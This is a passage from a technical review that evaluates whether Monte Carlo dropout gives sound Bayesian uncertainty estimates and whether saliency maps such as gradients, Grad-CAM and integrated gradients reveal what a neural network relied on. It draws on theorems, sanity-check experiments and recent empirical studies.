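*Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017) is often relevant to papers that mention "Bayesian dropout", but its result does not apply to MC dropout as Gal and Ghahramani described it. The paper examines a method that multiplies weights by Gaussian noise instead of switching units on and off. This method uses a log-uniform prior, with density proportional to $1/|w|$, because that prior makes the divergence independent of the average size of the weights.

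The area under the prior $1/|w|$ is infinite, both near zero and far from it. Such a prior can still give a proper posterior if the data rule out enough of the possible weights, but here they usually do not, because a network with one weight set to zero can typically still explain the data to some extent. The posterior therefore also has infinite area around zero and cannot be normalized, so there is no proper posterior to approximate.

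Cutting the prior off at a very small and a very large value makes the total finite, but the answer then depends on the cut-offs. Hron and colleagues (2018) showed this with a classifier that had one weight and one observation. Depending on how they widened the allowed range, the posterior mean went to zero, to any positive number they chose, or to infinity. They suggested reading variational Gaussian dropout as ordinary fitting with a penalty, which may explain why it can still work well. Gal and Ghahramani used a bell-curve prior, which has a proper posterior, so the only difficulty for MC dropout is the approximating distribution.

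### What a dropout distribution can represent

Even with a sound objective, variational inference can fail because the chosen family contains nothing close to the posterior or because training picks a poor member of the family. Foong and colleagues examined both problems, measuring closeness by the predictions that the weights produce, since users rarely care about the weights themselves.

Their theorem on the family covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If dropout leaves the inputs alone, the variance of the network's output $f$ at an input $x$ is

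$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\max\big(0,\,a_i(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b],$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the weighted sum entering unit $i$, $w_i$ is the random weight leaving it, and $b$ is the output bias. As $x$ moves along a straight line, each $a_i$ changes at a constant rate, so each squared term is zero on one side of some point and rises as a parabola on the other. Adding such curves together gives a convex curve, which bends upwards everywhere. The variance between two points can therefore never exceed the larger of the variances at those points.

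So if the training data form two clusters and the network's uncertainty is low at both, it must be low between them too. Changing the dropout rate, prior or optimiser cannot prevent this, because the theorem covers every distribution in the family.

Exact Bayesian inference for a straight-line model also produces a convex variance, so a convex variance is not in itself a mistake. Foong and colleagues therefore estimated the exact posterior for their network in two ways. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is a slow but accurate way to draw samples from a posterior, and the exact answer for an infinitely wide network. The two agreed closely, and both were much less certain between the clusters of data than at them, whereas dropout was equally confident in both places.

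Adding a second hidden layer removes the restriction in principle. Foong and colleagues proved that a dropout network with two hidden layers and enough units can match any continuous pattern of predictions and variances as closely as desired, at any drop rate. The family therefore contains distributions with the right uncertainty in the gap.

This result also requires that dropout not be applied to the inputs. If dropout can remove inputs, then a network of any depth cannot be nearly certain at two points where its predictions differ widely, because with some probability a draw removes every input and the network then makes the same prediction at both points. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation puts dropout before every weight layer, including the first, which acts on the inputs, so the result does not hold for networks that follow the derivation exactly.

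Training also failed to find the good distributions. Foong and colleagues compared dropout's standard deviation with that of the infinitely wide network at 300 points on a line through both clusters. Dropout was often overconfident by about a factor of ten in the gap between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at the clusters, and adding layers didn't help. When they started variational training from weights that already gave the right uncertainty in the gap, further training removed it. So the objective is at least partly at fault, since otherwise a better starting point would have been enough.

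The same problem can affect decisions. Foong and colleagues used a dataset on ship engines with 14 input variables, and repeatedly labelled the example on which each model's prediction was most uncertain. After 50 rounds, the infinitely wide Bayesian network had a test error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 when it received random examples. A dropout network with one hidden layer had an error of 0.69, compared with 0.22 for random examples. Of the dropout networks, only the three-layer one did clearly better than with random examples, and its error was only about 10% lower. The main cause was that dropout did not become more certain about clusters from which many examples had already been taken, a behaviour Osband had predicted. The convex variance was not the main cause.

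Le Folgoc and colleagues used a linear model with 10 weights to show how sparse a dropout distribution is. Each weight is either on or off, which gives $2^{10}$ = 1,024 possible settings. None of these was the true model, so dropout gave the true model zero probability, and the divergence between the exact posterior and dropout's distribution was infinite. The divergence was 3.2 for an approximation that used a separate bell curve for each weight and 0.84 for one that allowed correlations between the weights.

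The zero probability is less serious than it sounds, because any continuous distribution also gives zero probability to a single exact setting. The figures that Le Folgoc and colleagues report for the bell curves are densities, not probabilities. It is fairer to compare how much probability each method gives to a small region around the true weights. A bell curve always gives that region some probability, but dropout gives it none unless one of the 1,024 settings falls inside.

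Their point about where the settings lie is harder to answer. Ten trained numbers determine the positions of all 1,024 settings, because each setting is the same list of ten numbers with some replaced by zero. Gal and Ghahramani had described this distribution as having many peaks, but dropout produces these peaks even when the posterior has only one. If the posterior has several because quite different explanations fit the data, dropout cannot move its own peaks independently to match them.

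### What the replies answer

Defenders of MC dropout can reply that the drop rate should not be fixed. In *Deep Insights*, Gal analysed linear regression with the rate included in the variational objective, and proved that the best rate falls to zero as data accumulate, so the spread vanishes, as it should. *Concrete Dropout* turns this into a practical method. A gradient cannot pass through a draw that is strictly 0 or 1, so the method replaces it with a number between 0 and 1, usually very close to one of them. Training can then adjust the rate along with the weights. An extra term in the loss pushes the rate towards one half, but weakens as the dataset grows.

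This answers Osband's objection that the spread never shrinks, but it doesn't ensure that it shrinks at the right speed. In the one-weight example, Gal's objective with a flat prior gives a best drop rate of

$$1-p = \frac{1}{1+e^{2n}}.$$

With one observation, the dropout rate is 12% and dropout's standard deviation is 0.65, while the posterior's is 1. With 10 observations, the rate is about two in a billion and dropout's standard deviation is 0.0001, while the posterior's is 0.32. Dropout becomes far too confident because its only alternative to the fitted weight is zero, and 10 observations are enough to rule zero out. In a real layer, many units share one rate, so the rate falls more slowly, and *Concrete Dropout* reports better-calibrated uncertainty in large models. But Osband and colleagues point out that the method has no guarantee on its error relative to exact Bayesian inference.

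Tuning the dropout rate by hand has a similar limit. Gal observed that a system that keeps learning would have to store its data and train a new model with a lower rate whenever enough had accumulated. The variational bound is also an unreliable guide to the rate. In one of Gal's experiments, the bound was best with half the units dropped, although the network made better test predictions without dropout. Choosing the rate on held-out data avoids that problem, but the evidence for the resulting scores is then how well they have performed in the past.

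Learning the dropout rate does not resolve the other objections. The distribution still consists of isolated points, so the ordinary KL divergence remains undefined, and Foong and colleagues' theorem on single-layer networks holds at every rate.

Another reply is that every practical approximation to a neural network's posterior is crude, so it is unfair to single out dropout. Foong and colleagues' own results partly support this. The standard alternative, which gives each weight an independent normal distribution, has a similar restriction in single-layer networks, and in their experiments it was also overconfident between clusters of data. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) adds that dropout methods give no indication of how good their approximation is.

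But some approximations are exact where dropout fails. In the one-weight example, the posterior is a bell curve, so an approximation chosen from the family of bell curves can match it exactly. Osband and colleagues instead train several copies of a model, each on observations with a little noise added and each pulled toward its own random starting guess. They proved that this produces exact samples from the posterior for linear models with bell-curve noise. Passing such a test does not show that a method works on a deep network, but failing it is informative because the correct answer is known and the problem could hardly be easier.

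Crude uncertainty scores are enough for some purposes. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that one of dropout's uncertainty measures was confined to a narrow range. Such scores might still identify the most uncertain example in a set, but they were less suitable for a method that relied on the actual values, for which the paper used a different approximation. A fixed threshold also depends on the actual values, although Yan and colleagues set theirs from measured errors.

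The most generous reply is that dropout changes the model and then does Bayesian inference on it. Gal considered a prior under which each group of weights is either exactly zero or drawn from a wide normal distribution. After some approximation, the best variational distribution for this prior sets groups of weights to zero at random, much as dropout does. Le Folgoc and colleagues gave a similar reinterpretation, in which each weight has an on-off switch that is on with prior probability $p$.

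This gives the isolated zeros a meaning, which weakens the complaint that they are arbitrary. It doesn't justify keeping their probability fixed, because Bayesian inference would update the switches as well as the weights. In the one-weight example, if the weight is fixed at 2 when its switch is on, the probability that the switch is off is 10% before any data. After 10 observations averaging 2, Bayes' rule reduces that probability to about two in ten billion, but MC dropout still turns the switch off with 10% probability. In Gal's version, the probability of a zero does depend on the data, and Gal describes a search over drop rates as only a partial imitation of this.

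One could instead treat the dropout switches as randomness that no amount of data should reduce. Osband's objection would then not apply, because the spread would have no reason to shrink, but the spread would no longer represent epistemic uncertainty.

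## What do Monte Carlo dropout's uncertainty estimates track in practice?

On data like the training data, MC dropout usually assigns higher uncertainty to a network's mistakes than to its correct answers. It is much less consistent at flagging unfamiliar inputs, which is what the Bayesian rationale was meant to justify. Some of its success may come from the network's ordinary output probabilities, with little contribution from dropout.

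### Detection, ranking and calibration

Researchers test an uncertainty score in three ways. A detection test checks whether uncertainty rises on inputs unlike the training data. A ranking test checks whether wrong answers tend to get higher uncertainty than correct ones. A calibration test checks whether stated probabilities match frequencies, for example, whether predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

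A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. A network that is right nine times in ten and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find its errors. A second network whose confidence is always 20 points too high is badly calibrated, but it may still tend to report lower confidence when it is wrong. Neither result shows how either network would behave on scans from a different hospital.

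The usual measure of detection is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

With a classifier, the score also depends on how one summarises the passes. If pass $t$ gives class $c$ the probability $p_{t,c}$, and $\bar p$ is the average over $T$ passes, the two common summaries are the entropy of the average and the mutual information:

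$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p_c \log_2 \bar p_c, \qquad \mathrm{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t).$$

Suppose every pass gives two classes 50% each. The entropy of the averaged prediction is 1 bit, but the mutual information is zero because the passes agree. If half the passes give 99% to one class and half give 99% to the other, the entropy is still 1 bit, but the mutual information is 0.92 bits. In theory, mutual information measures only epistemic uncertainty, while entropy also includes noise that more data would not remove.

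### Ranking errors

MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures for deep learning*, tested four networks that predict outcomes after radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. Two predict side effects (difficulty swallowing and dry mouth), and two predict two-year survival and tumour control. They compared MC dropout, using 50 passes, with an ensemble of ten separately trained networks and with test-time augmentation, which runs one network on 50 slightly altered copies of each patient's data. The test groups had 241 patients for the side effects and 85 for the other outcomes, all from one hospital.

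Removing the half of patients with the most uncertain predictions raised accuracy in predicting swallowing problems from 0.8 to over 0.9, with either dropout or the ensemble. Both methods were also more accurate on the more certain half for the other three outcomes. Test-time augmentation gave mixed results on the side effects. Dropout's AUROC for separating patients with and without swallowing problems was 0.86, slightly below the ordinary network's 0.88.

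This is good evidence that the score identifies likely errors, but weaker evidence that dropout is the reason. For a yes-or-no outcome, the entropy depends only on how close the average probability is to 50%. An ordinary network also outputs a probability, so one could remove its predictions closest to 50% in the same way. The same applies to Yan and colleagues' score for prostate outlines. Only 22% of the patients had swallowing problems, so predicting that nobody would have them is right about 78% of the time. The more certain half may be mostly patients who were plainly at low risk.

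MacRae and colleagues also retrained the networks on progressively larger groups of patients. Predictions improved, but MC dropout's uncertainty did not fall, although epistemic uncertainty should fall with more data. This is consistent with Osband's objection, but the problem was not limited to dropout, since the ensemble's uncertainty fell for only one of the four outcomes.

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, compared the summaries directly in a study of diabetic eye disease. They had a network grade 7,948 photographs of the retina and send the most uncertain ones to a doctor. When the network sent 20% of the photographs, it graded 29% of the remaining patients who needed treatment as safe if it chose the photographs by entropy, and 46% if it chose them by mutual information. Averaged over all possible referral rates, the figures were 25% and 43%.

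Isolating the supposedly epistemic part of the uncertainty made the score worse at finding dangerous errors. Even the highest average probability, which ignores disagreement between passes, did nearly as well as entropy, at 27%. With a variational Bayesian network in place of dropout, mutual information did better than entropy (44% against 60%). Toure and Stephens attribute the reversal to dropout's coarse samples. The dropout's position may also matter, because they applied it only before the final layer, so every pass used the same features.

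Some of their results favour dropout. With entropy as the score, the dropout network missed fewer patients on average than the Bayesian network did with any of the ten main scores they compared, though the networks also differed in accuracy. The best score for dropout, at 20%, was one that Toure and Stephens designed to detect disagreement between a safe grade and a dangerous one. Disagreement between passes can therefore be useful to someone who knows which confusions matter.

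Dropout's uncertainty estimates can also rank errors after the data have changed. *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) measured the rank correlation between uncertainty and error on simulated data, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Dropout scored 0.45 under a strong shift in the data, 0.21 under a moderate one and 0.42 under a mild one. An ensemble of five networks scored 0.83 under the strong shift but only 0.04 under the other two, probably because its members had converged to nearly the same solution. In these simulations, dropout is therefore the safer choice if the size of the shift is unknown, although a correlation of 0.21 leaves many errors with low uncertainty.

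### Calibration

In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It was 3.4 percentage points for an ordinary network, 2.1 for MC dropout and 0.7 for an ensemble. On heavily corrupted versions of the images, the gaps grew to 32, 25 and 21 points. Dropout had a smaller gap than the ordinary network both times, but a confidence threshold set on the clean images would have been badly wrong for the corrupted ones.

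The radiotherapy networks show no consistent improvement. MacRae and colleagues measured these calibration errors, where 0 is perfect:

| Method | Swallowing | Dry mouth | Survival | Tumour control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| MC dropout | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

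Dropout did better than the ordinary network on two outcomes and worse on two, but with so few patients, most of these differences could be chance. MacRae and colleagues still describe dropout and ensembles as strongly calibrated, by which they mean that accuracy rises with certainty. That is closer to ranking than to calibration in the sense used here.

Calibration also depends on settings the engineer chooses. In *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025) found calibration errors of 7.2% to 9.5% for standard MC dropout on a toy problem with points arranged in circles. Searching for better settings, including the dropout rate, roughly halved the error at each noise level. Good calibration in one dropout network is therefore weak evidence that another with a different dropout rate is well calibrated.

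### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The clearest failure comes from Djupskås and colleagues, whose experiment with a gap in the data is simple enough to show what the uncertainty should do. They drew training points from the curve

$$f(x) = \sin(4x) + r_0 + r_1 x + \left(r_2 + \tfrac12\right)x^2,$$

with random coefficients $r_0$, $r_1$ and $r_2$. The inputs ran from −1.3 to 1.3, with none between −0.5 and 0.5. They fitted a dropout network with two hidden layers and a 15% drop rate, a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, and a Bayesian neural network whose posterior they sampled.

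Increasing the data from 15 to 150 points improved all three fits, even inside the gap. Dropout's uncertainty stayed flat across the inputs, while the other two methods' 95% intervals widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. Raising the noise's standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.2 widened dropout's interval by about the same amount inside the gap as outside it.

Training the dropout network from different random starting points gave different curves with the same flat uncertainty. When Djupskås and colleagues combined the predictions of several of these networks, the uncertainty widened in the gap, because the predictions were similar near the data and differed away from it. Training without dropout brought the combined result even closer to the Bayesian ones. The useful information seems to have come from training several networks, as an ensemble does, which takes several times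 the computation.

They found the same flat uncertainty on a two-dimensional surface whose centre they had hidden from the network. The network made large errors there, so in this case the score failed at both ranking and detection.

These tests are small and synthetic, and their comparisons are inexact. The Bayesian network used a different nonlinear function from the dropout network, and the Gaussian process's uncertainty widens away from data by design. Neither gives the exact posterior of the dropout network. Foong and colleagues compared dropout more closely, with the infinitely wide version of the same network, and also found dropout overconfident between clusters of data.

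In larger image classifiers, dropout's uncertainty does change with the input. When Zamyatin and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers, a measure of disagreement between dropout passes rose from 0.022 to 0.122. But the entropy of the ordinary network's output also rose, from 0.073 to 0.480, and dropout was no better than the ordinary network at distinguishing the house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

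MC dropout did better on brain signals. Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, trained networks to recognise three movements that people made or imagined, then tested whether uncertainty rose on a fourth. Averaged over three datasets, MC dropout beat the six other methods they tried. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the average prediction, so the result doesn't depend on isolating epistemic uncertainty. Detection also worked better for people whose original three movements the network classified accurately.

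Khanal and Zhou (2026), in *Severe Domain Shift in Skeleton-Based Action Recognition*, got the opposite result. Their network recognised actions from three-dimensional recordings of people's joints, and they tested it on two-dimensional joint positions taken from gym videos. The table gives the AUROC for the three studies, with medians for the brain signals:

| Unfamiliar input | Ordinary network | MC dropout | Ensemble |
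|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (Zamyatin and colleagues) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Brain signals, 9 people (Mulder and colleagues) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Brain signals, 12 people (Mulder and colleagues) | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Brain signals, 62 people (Mulder and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Gym videos (Khanal and Zhou) | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The gym videos should have been easy to detect, because Khanal and Zhou filled in the missing depth coordinate with zeros, and a one-line check for zeros would have found every clip. The network was right on only 1.6% of the clips, so even a perfect uncertainty ranking would have left about 97% of the more confident half of its predictions wrong. Khanal and Zhou treat dropout's 99.4% error rate in that half as a failure of the uncertainty score, but the detection figures are better evidence against dropout.

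The most favourable result comes from a task close to Yan and colleagues'. *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* used MC dropout with a network that outlines organs on prostate scans. Mutual information averaged over a whole scan perfectly separated familiar scans from unfamiliar ones. In *Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines*, dropout's uncertainty also rose as the researchers altered the inputs, though less than an ensemble's did. All but one of the methods in that study detected its largest real shift, a change in the technology for measuring gene activity.

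In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) rate MC dropout as medium at detection, clearly above an ordinary network's confidence and below ensembles. They base the rating mainly on a 2019 benchmark and warn that rankings change with the dataset and the kind of shift. The newer results support the warning more than the rating. Dropout clearly beat the ordinary network on two of the three brain-signal datasets, roughly tied with it on the third and on the house numbers, and clearly lost to it on the gym videos.

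These results are too uneven to replace the Bayesian rationale. An engineer who wants to rely on the score for unfamiliar inputs has to test it on the kind of distribution shift the system will face, which is often impossible before deployment because nobody knows what that shift will be.

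## Do saliency maps show what a model relied on?

Saliency maps show what a model relied on only in limited cases, and some methods can be trusted much more than others. Two common kinds of map barely change when researchers replace the model's trained weights with random numbers. Other kinds do change with the model, but users still struggle to tell from them whether a network diagnosed an X-ray from the bone or from a hospital tag in the corner. The uniqueness proof for one method, integrated gradients, is still valid, but it doesn't support the conclusions users often draw from the method's maps.

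### How the maps are computed

The simplest saliency map is the gradient $\partial S/\partial x$, which measures how fast the score $S$ for a class rises as each pixel gets brighter, with the model's weights held fixed. In a linear model, $S = w \cdot x$, the gradient is the list of coefficients $w$, which analysts routinely inspect to see what drives a prediction. A network behaves roughly like a linear model for small changes to the input, so its gradient should be informative in the same way.

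Gradient maps look noisy, and several methods are designed to clean them up. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the picture and averages their gradients. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through each ReLU unit, which produces maps with sharp object outlines.

Grad-CAM starts from a deeper layer. A convolutional network slides small filters over the picture, and each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern appears. Channels in the last convolutional layer carry the most meaning, though their grid is coarse. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of channel $k$ in cell $(i,j)$ and $Z$ is the number of cells, Grad-CAM computes

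$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \mathrm{map}_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ measures how much the class score depends on channel $k$, so the map is high wherever the important channels are active.

Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over all cells, which assumes that the channel matters equally everywhere. If a channel is equally active in all 49 cells of a 7 × 7 grid but only one cell affects the score, Grad-CAM marks all 49 equally. The assumption does hold at the last layer of a network that averages each channel over the whole picture before a linear classifier, because the gradient is then the same in every cell. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) proved that the average approximates the gradients no better than a spatial pattern estimated from the gradients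 themselves, and usually worse. Its method uses such a pattern and also combines layers of different resolution. On brain scans, the peak of the resulting map fell inside the tumour 71% more often than that of the best existing method tested.

Integrated gradients were designed for a problem that the plain gradient cannot handle. Take a network with one input,

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although the output would have been 0 instead of 1 without the input. Integrated gradients compare the input with a baseline $x'$ that stands for its absence, such as a black picture, and add up the gradients along the straight line between the two:

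$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore ½, and the integrated gradient is 2 × ½ = 1.

### The axioms behind integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced this method after giving up on experimental tests of saliency maps. If a map marks the leaf behind a butterfly, the map may be wrong, or the network may really be using the leaf. Covering the leaf and running the network again doesn't settle the matter, because the network has never seen such a picture. They could not think of any test that separated these sources of error, so they listed properties that a good method should have:

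| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero |
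| Linearity | A weighted sum of two networks gets the weighted sum of their scores |
| Symmetry | Two interchangeable features with equal values in the input and in the baseline get equal scores |

The plain gradient violates sensitivity in the example above, and guided backpropagation violates it too. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that two other popular methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), violate implementation invariance.

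The uniqueness argument starts from a theorem in economics about dividing a project's cost among its participants. The theorem implies that only path methods, which add up gradients along some route from the baseline to the input, satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, dummy and linearity together. Sundararajan and colleagues then proved that the straight line is the only route that also satisfies symmetry.

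Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that a method that averages over several routes from baseline to input can satisfy all the axioms that integrated gradients does. The Shapley value does this by switching the features from baseline to input one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging each feature's effect. The widely used method SHAP approximates it. Take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), so the output is 1. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

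The example also shows how easily users can misread a score of zero. Integrated gradients give $x_2$ a score of zero, yet resetting $x_2$ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. The dummy axiom guarantees that irrelevant features score zero, but relevant features can score zero too. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* presents axioms as a way to ensure that a method accurately tracks each feature's contribution, but in this example two methods that satisfy all the axioms disagree.

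Trained networks show a similar problem. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) used datasets whose labels follow simple logical formulas, so they knew which inputs each answer required. Every method they analysed missed some of the required information in some scenarios, and many gave irrelevant inputs scores above zero. This is partly because a map gives each input a single number, which cannot show that an input matters only in combination with another.

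### Maps of random networks

A map that explains a trained network should change if the network loses everything it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) tested this on Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and on smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothes. They replaced the weights with random numbers one block at a time, starting from the output, until no trained weights remained. At each stage they compared the new map with the original, by eye and with several similarity measures.

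Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps did not change at any stage, and neither did guided Grad-CAM maps, which multiply a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. The maps that failed to change looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned no real connection between pictures and labels. If a map of a CT scan looked the same after a network had trained on random diagnoses, the map could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis. The maps from Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed, as they had in the first test. Those from guided backpropagation changed somewhat, but still marked most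 of each digit as evidence.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of weights had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute importance stayed similar to the original. But when Adebayo and colleagues kept the plus and minus signs, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline persists because integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, so with a black baseline the picture itself appears in the map. For a linear model with random weights, the gradient map is white noise, while the integrated-gradients map is a noisy copy of the picture.

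Only some saliency methods failed these tests. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, and the result for integrated gradients depends on whether the user looks at the signs of the attributions. The failures did not refute a theorem. Guided backpropagation seems to have become popular mostly because it produced clear pictures, and the tests found that a map's appearance is misleading.

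Researchers now run the weight test routinely, and it still reveals failures. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that randomising a network's classifier barely changed maps computed from the network's activations alone, without gradients for the chosen class.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the result of a sanity check depends on the task as well as the saliency method. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, and an untrained one probably will too, so a correct map could look the same for both.

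Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the saliency maps for a trained and an untrained network ought to differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they paired photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and trained the network to name only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation marked both objects for the untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. Plain gradients did the same, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer either method.

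Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the test measures similarity. They proved that unrelated noise gets almost the lowest possible similarity on one of its measures, the structural similarity index. A method that returned new random noise for every model would therefore pass easily while explaining nothing. Plain gradients in ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do well.

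They also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay the same when weights are randomised. If the early layers pass on no signal from the surface of a lake, the later layers cannot respond to it, whether their weights are trained or random. A faithful map should leave the lake blank in both cases. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer in such a network, the network's scores for 1,000 classes often remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a similar map was the right result.

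The comparison was an occlusion test, which blurs parts of the picture in order of their importance on the map and records how far the model's confidence falls. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test.

These objections are convincing against using the randomisation test to rank methods, but weaker against using it to rule methods out. Binder and colleagues' point about unchanged early layers cannot explain why guided backpropagation maps stayed the same once every layer was random. Yona and Greenfeld's argument may explain it, but someone looking at such a map of an ordinary photograph still can't tell whether the network was trained. The occlusion result may have a similar cause, since blurring an object's outlines would probably hurt any good classifier of that picture,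 whatever else it relied on.

### The impossibility theorem

Users often read a map as a prediction about what would happen if the input changed. A loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and an engineer wants to know whether a watermark affects a diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of cancer trials that concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on overall survival. The paper proves that a large class of methods cannot guarantee that such inferences are correct.

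The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model shows near an input $x$, such as whether its output rises or falls with income, and has only the attribution to go on. Let specificity (Spec) be the probability of a right answer if the model shows the first behaviour, and sensitivity (Sens) the probability if it shows the second, each for the worst-case model. Then, whatever rule the user follows,

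$$\mathrm{Spec} \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}.$$

Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

Functions of one input show why. Completeness then fixes the score at $f(x) - f(x')$, whatever happens in between. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the following three functions all get a score of 1:

| Function | Effect of a small increase at $x = 2$ |
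|---|---|
| Rises from 0 to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat | None |
| Rises from 0 to 3 at $x = 1$, then falls steadily, passing 1 at $x = 2$ | Output falls |
| Falls from 0 to −1 at $x = 1$, then rises steadily, passing 1 at $x = 2$ | Output rises |

The first is the function that Sundararajan and colleagues used to argue against plain gradients. Its gradient of 0 correctly describes the effect of a small change, and its integrated gradient of 1 correctly describes the difference from the baseline. The gradient of 0 violates the sensitivity axiom, although it may be the value the engineer with the watermark needs.

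The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both by adjusting what the model does further away. The proof requires continuous inputs (or discrete ones with more than a few values), a baseline that extends beyond the region near the input, and a class of models that includes functions made of a few flat pieces. Ordinary neural networks easily meet the last condition.

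The uniqueness proof for integrated gradients is still correct, but satisfying the axioms doesn't show that a method is a good guide to the model's behaviour. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the theorem differently, as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. In fact, integrated gradients satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, and satisfying them is what can make the method a poor guide.

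The theorem covers the worst case, and a trained network might be far from it, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For the simple family $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they proved that under mild conditions on the baseline, a complete and linear method gets the sign of the slope at $x = 1$ wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of small images, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment.

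The image experiments tested single pixels, so they are less relevant to someone reading a heat map, who looks at whole regions. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments did not test groups.

The theorem doesn't apply to several approaches. If the model is linear, most methods recover its behaviour exactly. Plain gradients reliably show how the output responds to small enough changes in the input. In the experiments on tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) sometimes did much better than guessing, but none of them did so on images. The theorem also doesn't cover Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM's values don't add up to a difference in output, but that doesn't show that Grad-CAM is reliable.

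The most dependable alternative is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ times the change in the input. To find out whether a change of up to $\delta$ in one feature can move the output by $\varepsilon$, $n$ random trials never give a false alarm, and they detect a real effect with probability of at least

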